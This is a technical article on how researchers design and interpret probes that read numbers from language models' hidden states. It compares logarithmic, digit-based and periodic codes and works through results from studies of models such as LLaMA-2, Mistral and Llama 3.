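# Designing probes for numbers inside language models

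## What a number probe is and what it assumes

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, which can carry information that never reaches the output. A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on these lists to predict one chosen property, while the language model stays fixed. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method back to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from the vectors of single words. A number probe predicts a quantity, which may be a numeral in the text or a value the model has to work out.

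One problem will serve as the example throughout. A shop has 47 pens, receives 38 and sells 26. How many pens does it have left? Most people add 47 + 38 = 85, then subtract 26 to get 59. Here 85 is an intermediate value, meaning a number computed on the way to the answer. A model that answers "59" at once never writes 85 and may not even compute it, since it could get the same answer from 38 − 26 = 12 and 47 + 12 = 59.

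### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, numerals or single digits. Some models treat 47 as one token and others as two. The model then converts each token into a vector called an embedding. The length of this vector is fixed for the model and is often several thousand numbers.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the standard design, each layer adds two outputs to the vector at every position. One comes from an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and the other comes from a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at its own position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after a given layer as a running sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. The vector at one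 token position after one layer is called a hidden state.

A model with 32 layers produces 800 hidden states for a prompt of 25 tokens, one per token at each layer. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden states at tokens before 38 can't depend on it. If the model computes 85 at all, it does so at the token 38 or later.

### The assumption about the state

Probe design rests on a guess about how a number sits in the hidden state. A general form of that guess is

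h = A · c(v) + u + e

where h is the hidden state and v is the number, here 85. The code c(v) is a short list of numbers that depends only on v. The matrix A places this list in the much longer hidden state and gives each entry of the code a direction of its own. The context u stands for everything else in the state, for instance that the text concerns pens. The noise e is whatever remains.

The literature offers three candidates for the code:

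- In a magnitude code, c(85) is 85 itself, or its logarithm, log₂ 85 ≈ 6.41.
- In a digit code, c(85) is (8, 5), with each decimal digit held separately.
- In a periodic code, c(85) is the pair cos(2π·85/T), sin(2π·85/T) for several periods T; the period T = 10 gives (−1, 0).

Some evidence supports each of them, and one state may contain several. They can also be hard to tell apart. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) points out that a linear probe can succeed on a smooth logarithmic code over short stretches, where the code is close to straight.

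The formula is a hypothesis. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) start from a looser one, that the hidden state is some function of the number and the surrounding tokens. Adding up separate directions is a form of the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues report good support for a weak version of that hypothesis (some concepts work this way) and substantial evidence against a strong one (all of them do). The formula only requires the state to be linear in the code, so the code itself can be a curved function of the number, as the periodic code is.

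Applying a linear probe with weights W and offset b to such a state gives

W·h + b = W·A·c(v) + W·u + W·e + b

The probe succeeds when W·A turns the code into the quantity it should return and the context and noise terms stay small. If the columns of A are linearly independent, some W exists for every target that is a weighted sum of the code's entries, but the context and noise terms can still make that W useless. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about 300 million parameters on the same text, a transformer and an LSTM (an older design that processes text one step at a time), and examined the embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999. The LSTM's embeddings had the stronger signal of period 10, but a linear probe for the last digit scored at chance on them and did well on the transformer's. In the LSTM, the embeddings of numbers with the same last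 digit differed so much from one another, and in such unfavourable directions, that the probe could not pick out the signal.

The formula also assumes that A stays the same across texts. If a model represented 85 differently in counts of pens and in prices, a probe trained on the counts would fail on the prices. The formula further assumes that u does not vary with v in the training data. If larger numbers always appear in longer sentences, for example, a probe can score well by reading sentence length instead of the number.

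### The choices in every probe

Researchers often describe a probe's design only as "linear". That specifies one of several design choices, and the others matter at least as much for numbers.

The first step in designing a probe is to choose a token position and a layer. Zhu and colleagues gave models questions of the form "What is the sum of a and b?" and probed for each input at its last digit and for the model's answer at the last token of the text, at every layer. For 85 there is no such obvious place, so the usual procedure is to sweep over positions and layers. A sweep may still fail to find a value. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, ran one on a small model that solves chained multiplications and additions without writing out the steps. With two steps in the chain, the intermediate value was readable before the answer. With four or more, only the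 last one or two intermediate values were reliably readable. The best of 800 places will also look good partly by luck, so the place should be chosen on a validation set, separate from the data that give the final score.

The target is the form in which the probe must return the number. For 85, the target could be the value itself, its base-2 logarithm (6.41), its last digit (5), a point on a circle, or the class "85" among a thousand classes. Zhu and colleagues chose log₂ because their numbers ran from two digits to ten, and the few largest would have dominated a regression on the raw values. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses the same target and applies the probe at the last token of each numeral.

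The map predicts the target from the hidden state. Linear regression predicts a number as ŷ = w·h + b, a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state plus a constant, and picks the weights that minimise the squared error over the training examples. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, which helps when the hidden state has more entries than there are examples. Logistic regression predicts a class. It computes a score s_k = w_k·h + b_k for each class k, then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(s_k) by their sum. Training raises the probability of the correct class. A neural-network probe puts one or more layers of non-linear units between the hidden state and the prediction. Zhu and colleagues tried one with 256 units and found no clear advantage over the linear probe for their target.

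The scoring rule decides what counts as success. R-squared is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than predicting the mean, and it can be negative on new data. Exact accuracy is the share of cases in which the probe predicts the right integer, after rounding for a regression or taking the most probable class for a classifier. The two can differ widely. For example, if the integers are spread evenly from 0 to 999 and the probe's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, R² is 0.999 but exact accuracy is about 4%.

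Two other probe designs differ in what they predict. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, use probes that predict a number's digits. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, use probes that predict the whole integer, treating each integer as a separate class.

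| Choice | Zhu and colleagues | Levy and Geva | Kadlčík and colleagues (best probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and layer | last digit of each input, last token for the answer; all layers | last token of the number; all layers | the number's embedding, before the first layer |
| Target | log₂ of the value | each digit as a point on a circle | class label of the integer |
| Map | ridge regression | linear map to two coordinates, then an angle | linear classifier with label vectors built from sine waves |
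| Scoring rule | R², correlation, squared error, share within 1% | share with all digits right | exact accuracy |

### Held-out numbers and shuffled labels

A probe's high score on its training data means very little. If a hidden state has 4,096 entries and the training set has 1,000 examples, a linear regression can almost always fit any labels, including random ones. The score has to come from examples that were not used to train the probe.

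A number probe has to be tested on integers that were absent from its training set, not just on new sentences. If the training set contains many problems whose intermediate value is 85, a classifier can learn to recognise those states and label them "85" without using anything that relates 85 to 84 or 86. Testing it on another problem with the value 85 will not reveal this. An ordinary random split by problem can easily miss it too, because there are fewer than a hundred two-digit numbers, so a thousand problems with two-digit inputs must repeat them many times.

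Levy and Geva avoided the difficulty by training on 1,800 numbers and testing on 200 others. Kadlčík and colleagues had to split the numbers too, because an embedding table contains only one vector for each token. They divided the integers into 20 parts and tested on each part after training on the other 19. An ordinary logistic regression always fails such a test because it never learns weights for a class that is missing from its training data. Their classifier computes each integer's label vector from a fixed formula, so it can predict integers that were not in its training data.

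A second safeguard is to train the same probe again on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the standard version for words. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used it wherever that word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

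Their results on ELMo, a language model from 2018, show why the second number matters. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one layer of 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the network could have got most of its score by memorizing. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

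The number version of the control gives every state with the value 85 the same random label, such as 31, and does likewise for every other value. If values recur between training and test data, the control's score measures memorisation, as it does for words. If the test integers are new, the training labels carry no information about the test labels, so the control should score at chance, and a higher score points to a leak in the experiment. Kadlčík and colleagues ran two checks of this second kind, one with random vectors in place of the embeddings and one with the embeddings in shuffled order, and required an accuracy of zero on both.

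Control tasks are less suited to intermediate values. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences, and an intermediate value such as 85 is a property of a whole problem. A designer has to decide which shortcut a probe is likely to take and build the control around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses the risk that a probe could score well just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning a state is. One of its controls gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), where the labels follow a running computation, the control moves whole sequences of labels from one text to another. The control probes stayed at the baseline, while the real probes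 for parity and bracket nesting scored 0.9997 or higher.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the reasoning behind selectivity by questioning the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The objection has some force for numbers because a random label for 85 is still a function of 85, so a state that identifies the integer very clearly also makes the control task easier. A high control score on recurring values is a reason to distrust the probe's accuracy, but it does not show that the state lacks the number.

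### What a reader can use

These precautions depend on what it means for a state to contain a number. In Shannon's information theory, the answer is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another to an observer with unlimited computing power. This measure doesn't help with intermediate values, because the input text already has all the information about them before the first layer runs, and no later computation can add any. For example, the numerals 47 and 38 determine their sum, 85.

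Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited observer with a chosen family of predictors, V. Their example is an encrypted message, which contains the sender's plans in full and is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true value) that any member of V can reach for Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest it can reach after seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

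I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it equals R² times the variance of Y. The R² of a linear probe therefore measures the information that linear predictors can use. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. For example, a later layer can make 85 easier for a linear probe to read. Sums need extra care, because a linear probe can do the addition itself.

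A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on its family, as a small constructed example shows. Suppose a noiseless hidden state holds the tens digit and the units digit of every number from 0 to 99, each as a point on a circle, so that the state fully determines the number. The best possible linear regression onto the value has an R² of 0.63. It predicts the same value, about 77, for both 85 and 65, and none of its hundred predictions rounds to the correct integer. A probe with one extra step, which maps the state linearly to each circle and then takes the angle, recovers all hundred numbers without error.

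Belinkov reports that some researchers argue for using the most powerful probe available because it gives the best estimate of the information present. But a powerful probe can do the computing itself. Given a state that contains 47 and 38, a large enough network will return 85 whether or not the language model computed the sum. A powerful probe also needs more data, since the error bounds of Xu and colleagues widen as the family of probes becomes more complex, and a table of a thousand number embeddings can't supply more examples. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes by default and caution where only a non-linear one succeeds. For numbers, a middle course is to keep the probe linear and change its target to match how the model encodes them. This requires a specific hypothesis about the encoding, and a probe built on the wrong hypothesis can miss a number that is there.

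## Magnitude codes: linear and logarithmic

The magnitude code is the simplest of the three candidates, with a single direction for the number. It has a linear and a logarithmic version:

linear: h = a · v + u + e

logarithmic: h = a · log₂ v + u + e

The vector a is the only column of the matrix A, and u and e are again the context and the noise. In a linear code, going from 85 to 86 moves the state as far as going from 850 to 851. In a logarithmic code, equal ratios produce equal steps. Going from 85 to 170 moves the state as far as going from 850 to 1,700, and the step from 850 to 851 is about a tenth as long as the step from 85 to 86.

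### How wide the range has to be

Between 80 and 90, the linear and logarithmic codes are practically the same. The base-2 logarithms of 80 and 90 are 6.322 and 6.492, and a straight line between them gives 6.407 at 85, where the true logarithm is 6.409. The difference is about a seventh of the logarithmic step from 85 to 86, so even a little noise hides it. From 1 to 1,000, the codes differ greatly, because the logarithmic step from 1 to 2 is almost 700 times as long as the step from 999 to 1,000.

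R² expresses this in one number, namely how well a straight-line function of v predicts log₂ v, or the other way round:

| Numbers in the data | R² between v and log₂ v |
|---|---|
| Every integer from 80 to 90 | 0.9997 |
| Every integer from 10 to 99 | 0.93 |
| Every integer from 1 to 999 | 0.76 |
| 2 to 10 digits, equally many of each length | 0.30 |

Data with equally many numbers of each digit length separate the linear and logarithmic codes much better than numbers spread evenly over a range. Nine tenths of the integers from 1 to 999 have three digits, and extending the range further only lowers the R² between a number and its logarithm towards 0.75, so the two codes remain hard to tell apart.

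By this calculation, a probe for the raw values from 1 to 999 could reach an R² of at most 0.76 if the state held only a logarithmic direction. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) reports linear regressions from the embeddings of integers up to 999 to their raw values. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 21.5 for ELMo and 64.4 for BERT, another early language model, against 275 for random vectors. If the test numbers were evenly spread, the first two errors correspond to an R² of about 0.994 and 0.95, so those embeddings held something besides a logarithmic direction. A good score for one target does not rule out the other code, since the embeddings may have held either a linear code or a logarithmic code plus other directions that the regression could combine to approximate the raw values.

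A poor score for the raw value is also ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) describes two probes on number sequences, one for the difference between terms and one for the last number. The difference stayed readable at every layer, while the last number became harder to read in later layers. Each probe was an ordinary least-squares regression with 4,096 inputs and 4,500 training examples. With so few examples per input, such a regression has about 11 times the squared error of the best linear probe on new data, if the inputs are normally distributed. Part of the decline may come from the regression's sensitivity to noise, which ridge regression would reduce.

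### Linear probes for a logarithm

The word "linearly" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper describes the probe's map. The probe's target is log₂ v throughout, so if their result comes from one direction of the state, the code along that direction is logarithmic.

Other researchers have nevertheless treated the paper as evidence for a linear code. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, by Jon-Paul Cacioli, says Zhu and colleagues found that linear targets worked better than logarithmic ones, but they did not compare the two. Kadlčík and colleagues correctly describe the target as a logarithm, but present their own results as contradicting the claim that models encode numbers linearly. Much of the apparent conflict between "linear" and "logarithmic" findings is therefore a difference in terminology.

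Zhu and colleagues probed three open models, LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, using 9,000 addition problems. R² was high at every layer, including the first, but fewer than half of the predictions at each layer came within 1% of the true number.

The range of the numbers largely explains how both results can hold at once. According to the paper's appendix, the data contain 1,000 problems for each length from 2 to 10 digits, and both inputs of a problem have the same length. Suppose the numbers are uniform within each length. Then log₂ v has a variance of 0.72 around the mean for its length, whatever the length is. The nine means lie log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 apart and have a variance of 73.57. A probe that only counted digits would therefore reach

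R² = 73.57 / (73.57 + 0.72) = 0.990

The appendix supports the assumption, since the authors drew the problems at random within each length. The same calculation extends to a probe that also reads the leading digits:

| What the probe reads | R² | Predictions within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Number of digits | 0.990 | about 1% |
| Number of digits and first digit | 0.9998 | about 11% |
| Number of digits and first two digits | 0.999998 | more than 80% |

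An R² of 0.99 on these data can thus occur when predictions are typically off by a factor of 1.8. A state that held the number's length and first digit separately, with a direction for each possible digit, could produce even an R² of 0.9998 without a magnitude code. The share of predictions within 1% of the true value is far more informative. That share was under 50%, so the probes recovered less than the first two digits would supply.

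Other results in the paper show that the probes recovered more than the length. In LLaMA-2-7B, the first-layer predictions form horizontal bands, one for each length, as a digit counter's would. The predictions lie close to the true values by layer 10 and are noisy again by layer 30. Probes were also trained to predict a random number with as many digits as the two inputs. A digit counter would score equally well on this number and on the real inputs, but the probes consistently did better on the real ones. At positions before the second input appears, a probe for that input did only about as well as the probe for the random number, as expected if it was reading the length of the first input.

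An experiment on eight-digit numbers removes the digit-counting shortcut. LLaMA-2 splits each number into single digits, and the experiment probed at each digit for the value of the number up to that point, such as 123 at the third digit of 12345678. All the partial numbers at a given position have the same length, so counting digits can't help. The probes could still read the partial value at every position, but the share of predictions within 1% fell as the partial numbers grew longer.

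### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use. Zhu and colleagues checked for this in Mistral-7B on four-digit additions. They first used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another text to see how the output changes. The replacements came from problems whose first input was 9999. Before layer 14, replacing states at the digits of the input strongly changed the answer. After layer 20, only the state at the last token of the problem had a large effect.

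The worked example is 5678 + 1234 = 6912. Replacing only the layer 8 state at the digit 7 changed the answer to 6932, as if the first input had been 5698. A probe could read the partial value 999 from the replacement state, but the patch transferred only a 9 in the tens place. The model therefore seems to use the individual digit at the input digits, even though a probe can also read a running magnitude there.

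The second test used the probe's own direction at the last token. It added a vector of length 2, pointing towards larger numbers, at several consecutive layers. A trial succeeded if the model's answer increased. The best success rate was 73%, at layers 14 to 19, well above the baseline of stretching the state along its own direction. In one case the answer to 2936 + 3519 rose from 6455 to 12515.

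This is good evidence that the direction affects the size of the answer, but it does not show which code the model uses, because both codes predict an increase. A fixed push along the direction should add the same amount to every answer under a linear code, and multiply every answer by the same factor under a logarithmic one. Comparing the changes for small and large answers would distinguish the two.

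### Spacing without a chosen target

The target used to train a supervised probe can influence the spacing it finds between numbers. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using principal component analysis (PCA), which isn't given the numbers. It finds the direction along which a set of states varies most. They gave models prompts that repeat a few numbers, such as "12=12", and end with a new number and an equals sign. They took the state at that last equals sign and grouped the numbers around powers of ten, such as 981 to 1,020.

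Their scaling index β is the factor by which the gaps between successive groups grow along the main direction. The gaps between powers of ten grow tenfold, so β = 10 means linear spacing. A value of 1 means logarithmic spacing, and a value below 1 means even stronger compression. They repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), a supervised method that looks for the direction most strongly related to a target, here the raw number.

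| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The PCA values are all close to 1 and far from 10. The PLS values are higher for most models, and the one for Mistral-7B is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8.28. The two methods picked different layers, which accounts for some of the difference, but AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute it mainly to the target. A regression that predicts raw values reduces its error most by fitting the largest numbers, so it favours directions that spread them out. The spacing of a supervised probe's predictions is therefore weak evidence about the spacing in the model.

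The PCA result could also reflect length. Each power of ten adds one digit, so a state that held only the number of digits, in equal steps, would also give β = 1. A control replaced the numbers with random strings of letters of matching lengths. In Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, the main direction ordered the strings almost as well as the numbers (rank correlations of 0.89 for letters, against 0.94 and 0.96 for numbers). In the other four models, it ordered the strings much less well. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, it ordered even the numbers poorly, with a correlation of 0.41, so that model's β means little.

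The main direction also explained only part of the variance among number states in these models, between 31% and 60%. *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)* (Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar combination for embeddings from several major providers. Linear models reconstructed the numbers with an R² of at least 0.95, while principal components explained less than 40% of the variance.

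*Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) also found compression in ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, whose embeddings of single-token numbers lie closer to a logarithmic than to a linear scale. One explanation is that small numbers are much more common in text. *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* (Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues) compared nine models trained on four documented bodies of text. Where large numbers were less rare in the training text, β tended to be higher, meaning less compression. With so few models and bodies of text, other differences between the models could also produce this correlation.

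### The precision of a logarithmic readout

Because the probe works on a logarithmic scale, its errors are ratios. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, by Yuchi, Du and Eisner, reports the median relative error, which is 2^m − 1, where m is the median error in log₂. They tested seven open models on questions that ask which of two numbers is larger, one of them in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² against 580. In Mistral-7B, the probe had an R² above 0.998 and a median relative error of about 2.3%.

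The numbers had 2 to 9 digits, so length alone would give an R² of about 0.988 if they were uniformly distributed within each length. In scientific notation, the exponent gives the same information. The median error is again the better guide. Knowing the length and the first digit would leave a median error of about 4.5%, so the probe must be using more information than that.

At 850, an error of 2.3% is about 20, so half of the predictions should fall between 831 and 870. If the errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale and equally large for all numbers, a prediction for 850 rounds to the correct integer about 1.4% of the time. A prediction for 85, the intermediate value in the shop problem, does so about 14% of the time. Such a probe can show that a state holds a number of roughly the right size, but it cannot confirm that the model added 47 and 38 correctly.

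Performance was much worse on ordinary text. On numbers from scientific papers, R² was 0.51 and the median relative error was 19.06%, so half of the predictions for 850 fall outside 714 to 1,012. The study suggests that numbers with different roles in a paper may occupy different parts of the state, and it attributes the 2.3% to probes overfitted to one prompt format.

Probes show the same weakness when transferred between notations. A probe trained on ordinary numerals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary numerals. Training on both gave the R² of 0.998. So a single direction can work for both notations, but many directions that fit the training data for one fail on the other. A probe for intermediate values could fail in the same way if it is trained only on numerals written in the prompt.

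The probes were also used to compare numbers, by predicting the size of each number in a pair and checking which prediction was larger. When the two numbers differed by less than about 15%, the comparisons were no better than chance. This is worse than the headline error implies, because with two independent, normally distributed errors of that size, numbers 10% apart would still be ordered correctly about 98% of the time. The errors in these comparisons must have been considerably larger than the best figure for Mistral-7B.

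A separate classifier predicted which number was larger directly from the state at the end of the question. It did better on close pairs, and much better in four of the seven models, with overall accuracies from 93.5% to 98.9%. Yuchi and colleagues presume that those four models had already compared the numbers, so the classifier only had to read the result. For a two-step problem, this suggests probing for the intermediate result as well as the numbers used to compute it.

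A logarithmic code places neighbouring integers closer together as they grow, but this could be offset if the states of larger numbers also varied less. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, measured how far a number's state moves when the surrounding sentence changes. Along the main magnitude direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the spread for a number v shrank roughly as v^(−0.19). From 85 to 850, the spread therefore falls by about a third, while the step between neighbouring integers shrinks tenfold. On these figures, telling 850 from 851 is about six times as hard as telling 85 from 86. The measurement is rough because it uses five sentences per number and treats differences between sentences as a stand-in for random noise.

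### What 26 values can show

The most systematic evidence for logarithmic geometry is in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, which uses distances between states instead of a probe. Cacioli placed each of 26 numbers in five sentences, averaged the states for each number, and computed the 325 pairwise distances between the averages. He then tested whether these distances followed the difference between the two numbers or the difference between their logarithms.

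A logarithmic scale fit better than a linear one in all 96 combinations of model, layer and kind of quantity in the main analysis. Only 32 of these combinations concern plain numbers; the others concern durations and lengths. At the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct where the pattern was strongest, logarithmic differences explained 83% to 88% of the variation in the numerical distances, and linear differences explained 14% to 32%. When Cacioli separated the effects of logarithmic size and digit count, size explained 55% to 63% of the variation and digit count 8% to 15%, so digit count does not account for the pattern.

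This is strong evidence that the overall layout is compressed. The method can't identify the exact curve, as Cacioli acknowledges, because any smooth compression would give similar distances. It also can't show whether the states contain anything besides magnitude. The choice of numbers matters for that question, and the 26 values are 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 90, 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000.

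Every value above 15 ends in 0. A periodic code with a period of 2, 5 or 10 maps all numbers ending in 0 to the same point, because cos(2πv/T) is 1 and sin(2πv/T) is 0. However strong it is, it adds nothing to the distances among the 15 largest values. Only the eleven smallest values could show its effect, and a logarithmic code has its largest steps over that range.

Cacioli planned to test for leftover periodic structure only if the magnitude models fitted badly, defined as an R² below 0.20 in most layers of some language model for some kind of quantity. They fitted well everywhere, so the test never ran. A good fit does not justify skipping the test, because a state can hold both a strong magnitude code and a weaker periodic one. Kadlčík and colleagues, who used every integer from 0 to 999, recovered numbers more accurately with a sinusoidal probe than with a regression onto either the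 value or its logarithm. If the numbers at each length covered all ten final digits, the distance analysis could also be used to test for periodic structure.

The small set causes a different problem for a probe. Cacioli also trained a ridge regression to predict the logarithm from 4,096 inputs, and it had an R² of 1.0 at every layer. With so many more inputs than values, the perfect score is not evidence about the code and cannot help to choose a layer. Cacioli recognised this and checked the probe's direction against the main direction from PCA. At layer 5, pushing states along it changed the probabilities in a comparison task about four times as much as pushing them in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic layout was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2.

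Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, used an even smaller set, the numbers from 1 to 9. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematical text, they fitted one direction for size and took another from the difference between the average states of the odd and even numbers. The angle between the two directions was 88.8°, which they take as evidence that the model encodes parity independently of size. But the odd and even numbers in this set both average 5, so a linear magnitude code contributes nothing to the difference between their average states. An angle near 90° is therefore expected from this choice of numbers.

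The odd and even numbers formed separate clusters, so these states contain parity as well as size. If the same holds for larger numbers, a second probe for parity could distinguish 85 from 84 and 86, which a magnitude probe with an error of 2.3% cannot do reliably.

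## Digit codes and circular probes

In a digit code, the 8 and the 5 of 85 each have their own part of the hidden state:

h = A₁ · f(8) + A₀ · f(5) + u + e

The function f represents a single digit, and the matrices A₁ and A₀ give the tens and units digits separate directions. As before, u is the context and e is the noise. In a digit code, 85 can lie as close to 75 as to 84, because 75 and 84 each differ from 85 by one step in one digit.

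The simplest f gives each of the ten digits a direction of its own. Another choice spaces the digits evenly around a circle, 36° apart:

circle(d) = (cos(36° · d), sin(36° · d))

On this circle, 9 and 0 are neighbours, as on the wheel of a mileage counter. For the units digit, this circle is the same as in a periodic code with period 10.

### The circular probe

A circular probe is a linear map from the hidden state to a point in the plane. For a state with 4,096 entries, it is a matrix P with 2 rows and 4,096 columns. Levy and Geva trained a separate P for each digit place at each layer, choosing the matrix that minimises

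L(P) = Σ ‖P·h − circle(d)‖²

The sum runs over the training numbers, and d is each number's digit in that place. The two rows of P are ordinary linear regressions, one for the cosine and one for the sine.

To read the digit, the probe takes the direction of the predicted point (a, b) from the centre, as an angle between 0° and 360°, and divides by 36°:

d̂ = atan2(b, a) / 36°

The result is rarely a whole number, so it needs rounding, with 10 counting as 0. The function atan2 uses the signs of both coordinates, whereas a plain arctangent of b/a would give the same angle for opposite points on the circle, such as those for 3 and 8.

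Suppose the state holds 85. The exact target for the tens digit is the point at 8 × 36° = 288°, which is (0.31, −0.95). The exact target for the units digit is the point at 5 × 36° = 180°, which is (−1, 0). A real probe will miss both slightly:

| Digit place | Predicted point | Angle | Angle / 36° | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens | (0.25, −0.80) | 287.4° | 7.98 | 8 |
| Units | (−0.90, 0.10) | 173.7° | 4.82 | 5 |

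Any error below 18° leaves the digit unchanged. The distance from the centre doesn't affect the digit either. This helps when the states are noisy, because a least-squares fit then predicts points closer to the centre.

A circular probe can work even if the state contains no circle. If the state gave each digit its own direction, a linear map could send those ten directions to the ten points of the circle, and the probe would be just as accurate. Evidence for a circular layout therefore has to come from other results. Levy and Geva report that linear probes did worse than circular ones. When they plotted the states of Llama 3 8B along the two main directions of variation, the numbers from 0 to 999 formed a half circle, with a smaller one for 0 to 99 at its edge. Averages grouped by tens digit also followed a circular pattern. The half circles are weak evidence, because a smooth magnitude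 code can also bend into an arc in such a plot.

### Errors that follow the digits

Levy and Geva began by looking at models' wrong answers. If a model added numbers as magnitudes, with some noise, its wrong answers should cluster around the right one. They gave Llama 3 8B a set of 5,000 additions of seven numbers, with sums below 1,000, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on sums of 15 numbers.

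Carries could also explain part of this, since a missed carry into the tens place makes the answer wrong by exactly 10. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers and found that most wrong digits were off by one, which they trace to misjudged carries. Levy and Geva give the example 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, with 823 and 633 as typical wrong answers. Carrying 1 instead of 2 into the tens place would produce 823, but no carry error can produce 633, because the hundreds digits alone add up to 7.

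Their second task involves no addition, so it has no carries. Llama 3 8B had to pick the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed and 8% when the hundreds digit differed. A noisy magnitude comparison would fail most often on the units pairs, where the numbers are closest.

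### Probes on numbers up to 2,000

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each number up to 2,000 on its own and measured the share of numbers for which the probes got every digit right. They also trained probes for the numbers' digits in other bases, spacing the digits 360°/b apart for base b instead of 36°. In base 2,000, nearly every number is a single digit, so one circle has to represent the whole value.

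| Base | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 2,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The averages leave out the first few layers, where the last token of a multi-token number does not yet represent the whole number. The best-layer figures are slightly optimistic because the same 200 numbers were used both to choose the layer and to score it.

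Bases 9 and 11 give the most informative comparison with base 10. Their digits are about as far apart on the circle as decimal digits, and numbers have about as many digits in each base, yet accuracy falls from above 0.9 in base 10 to about 0.1. The states therefore favour base 10 in particular. Base 2 is harder to compare because numbers near 2,000 have 11 binary digits, and the probe must get all of them right. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 0.16 would correspond to about 85% per digit.

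The score below 1% in base 2,000 rules out a precise circular code for the whole value, but a rough one could still exist. Each integer gets only 0.18° of that circle, so the angle must be accurate to within 0.09°. Normally distributed angle errors with a standard deviation of 7° would give an accuracy of about 1% on this circle and about 99% on a circle of ten digits.

The base-5 accuracies of 0.67 and 0.72, for all digits together, are too high for a pure decimal digit code. In base 5, the numbers 80 to 84 have a middle digit of 1, and 85 to 89 have a 2. The tens digit narrows the middle digit down to two neighbouring values, and the units digit determines which is correct. A linear map from separate tens and units codes can't combine them in this way. Its best output is halfway between the two candidates, so it would be right about half the time. The states must therefore also contain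 something that depends on several decimal digits jointly, which could be a periodic code for the whole number, for instance with period 25.

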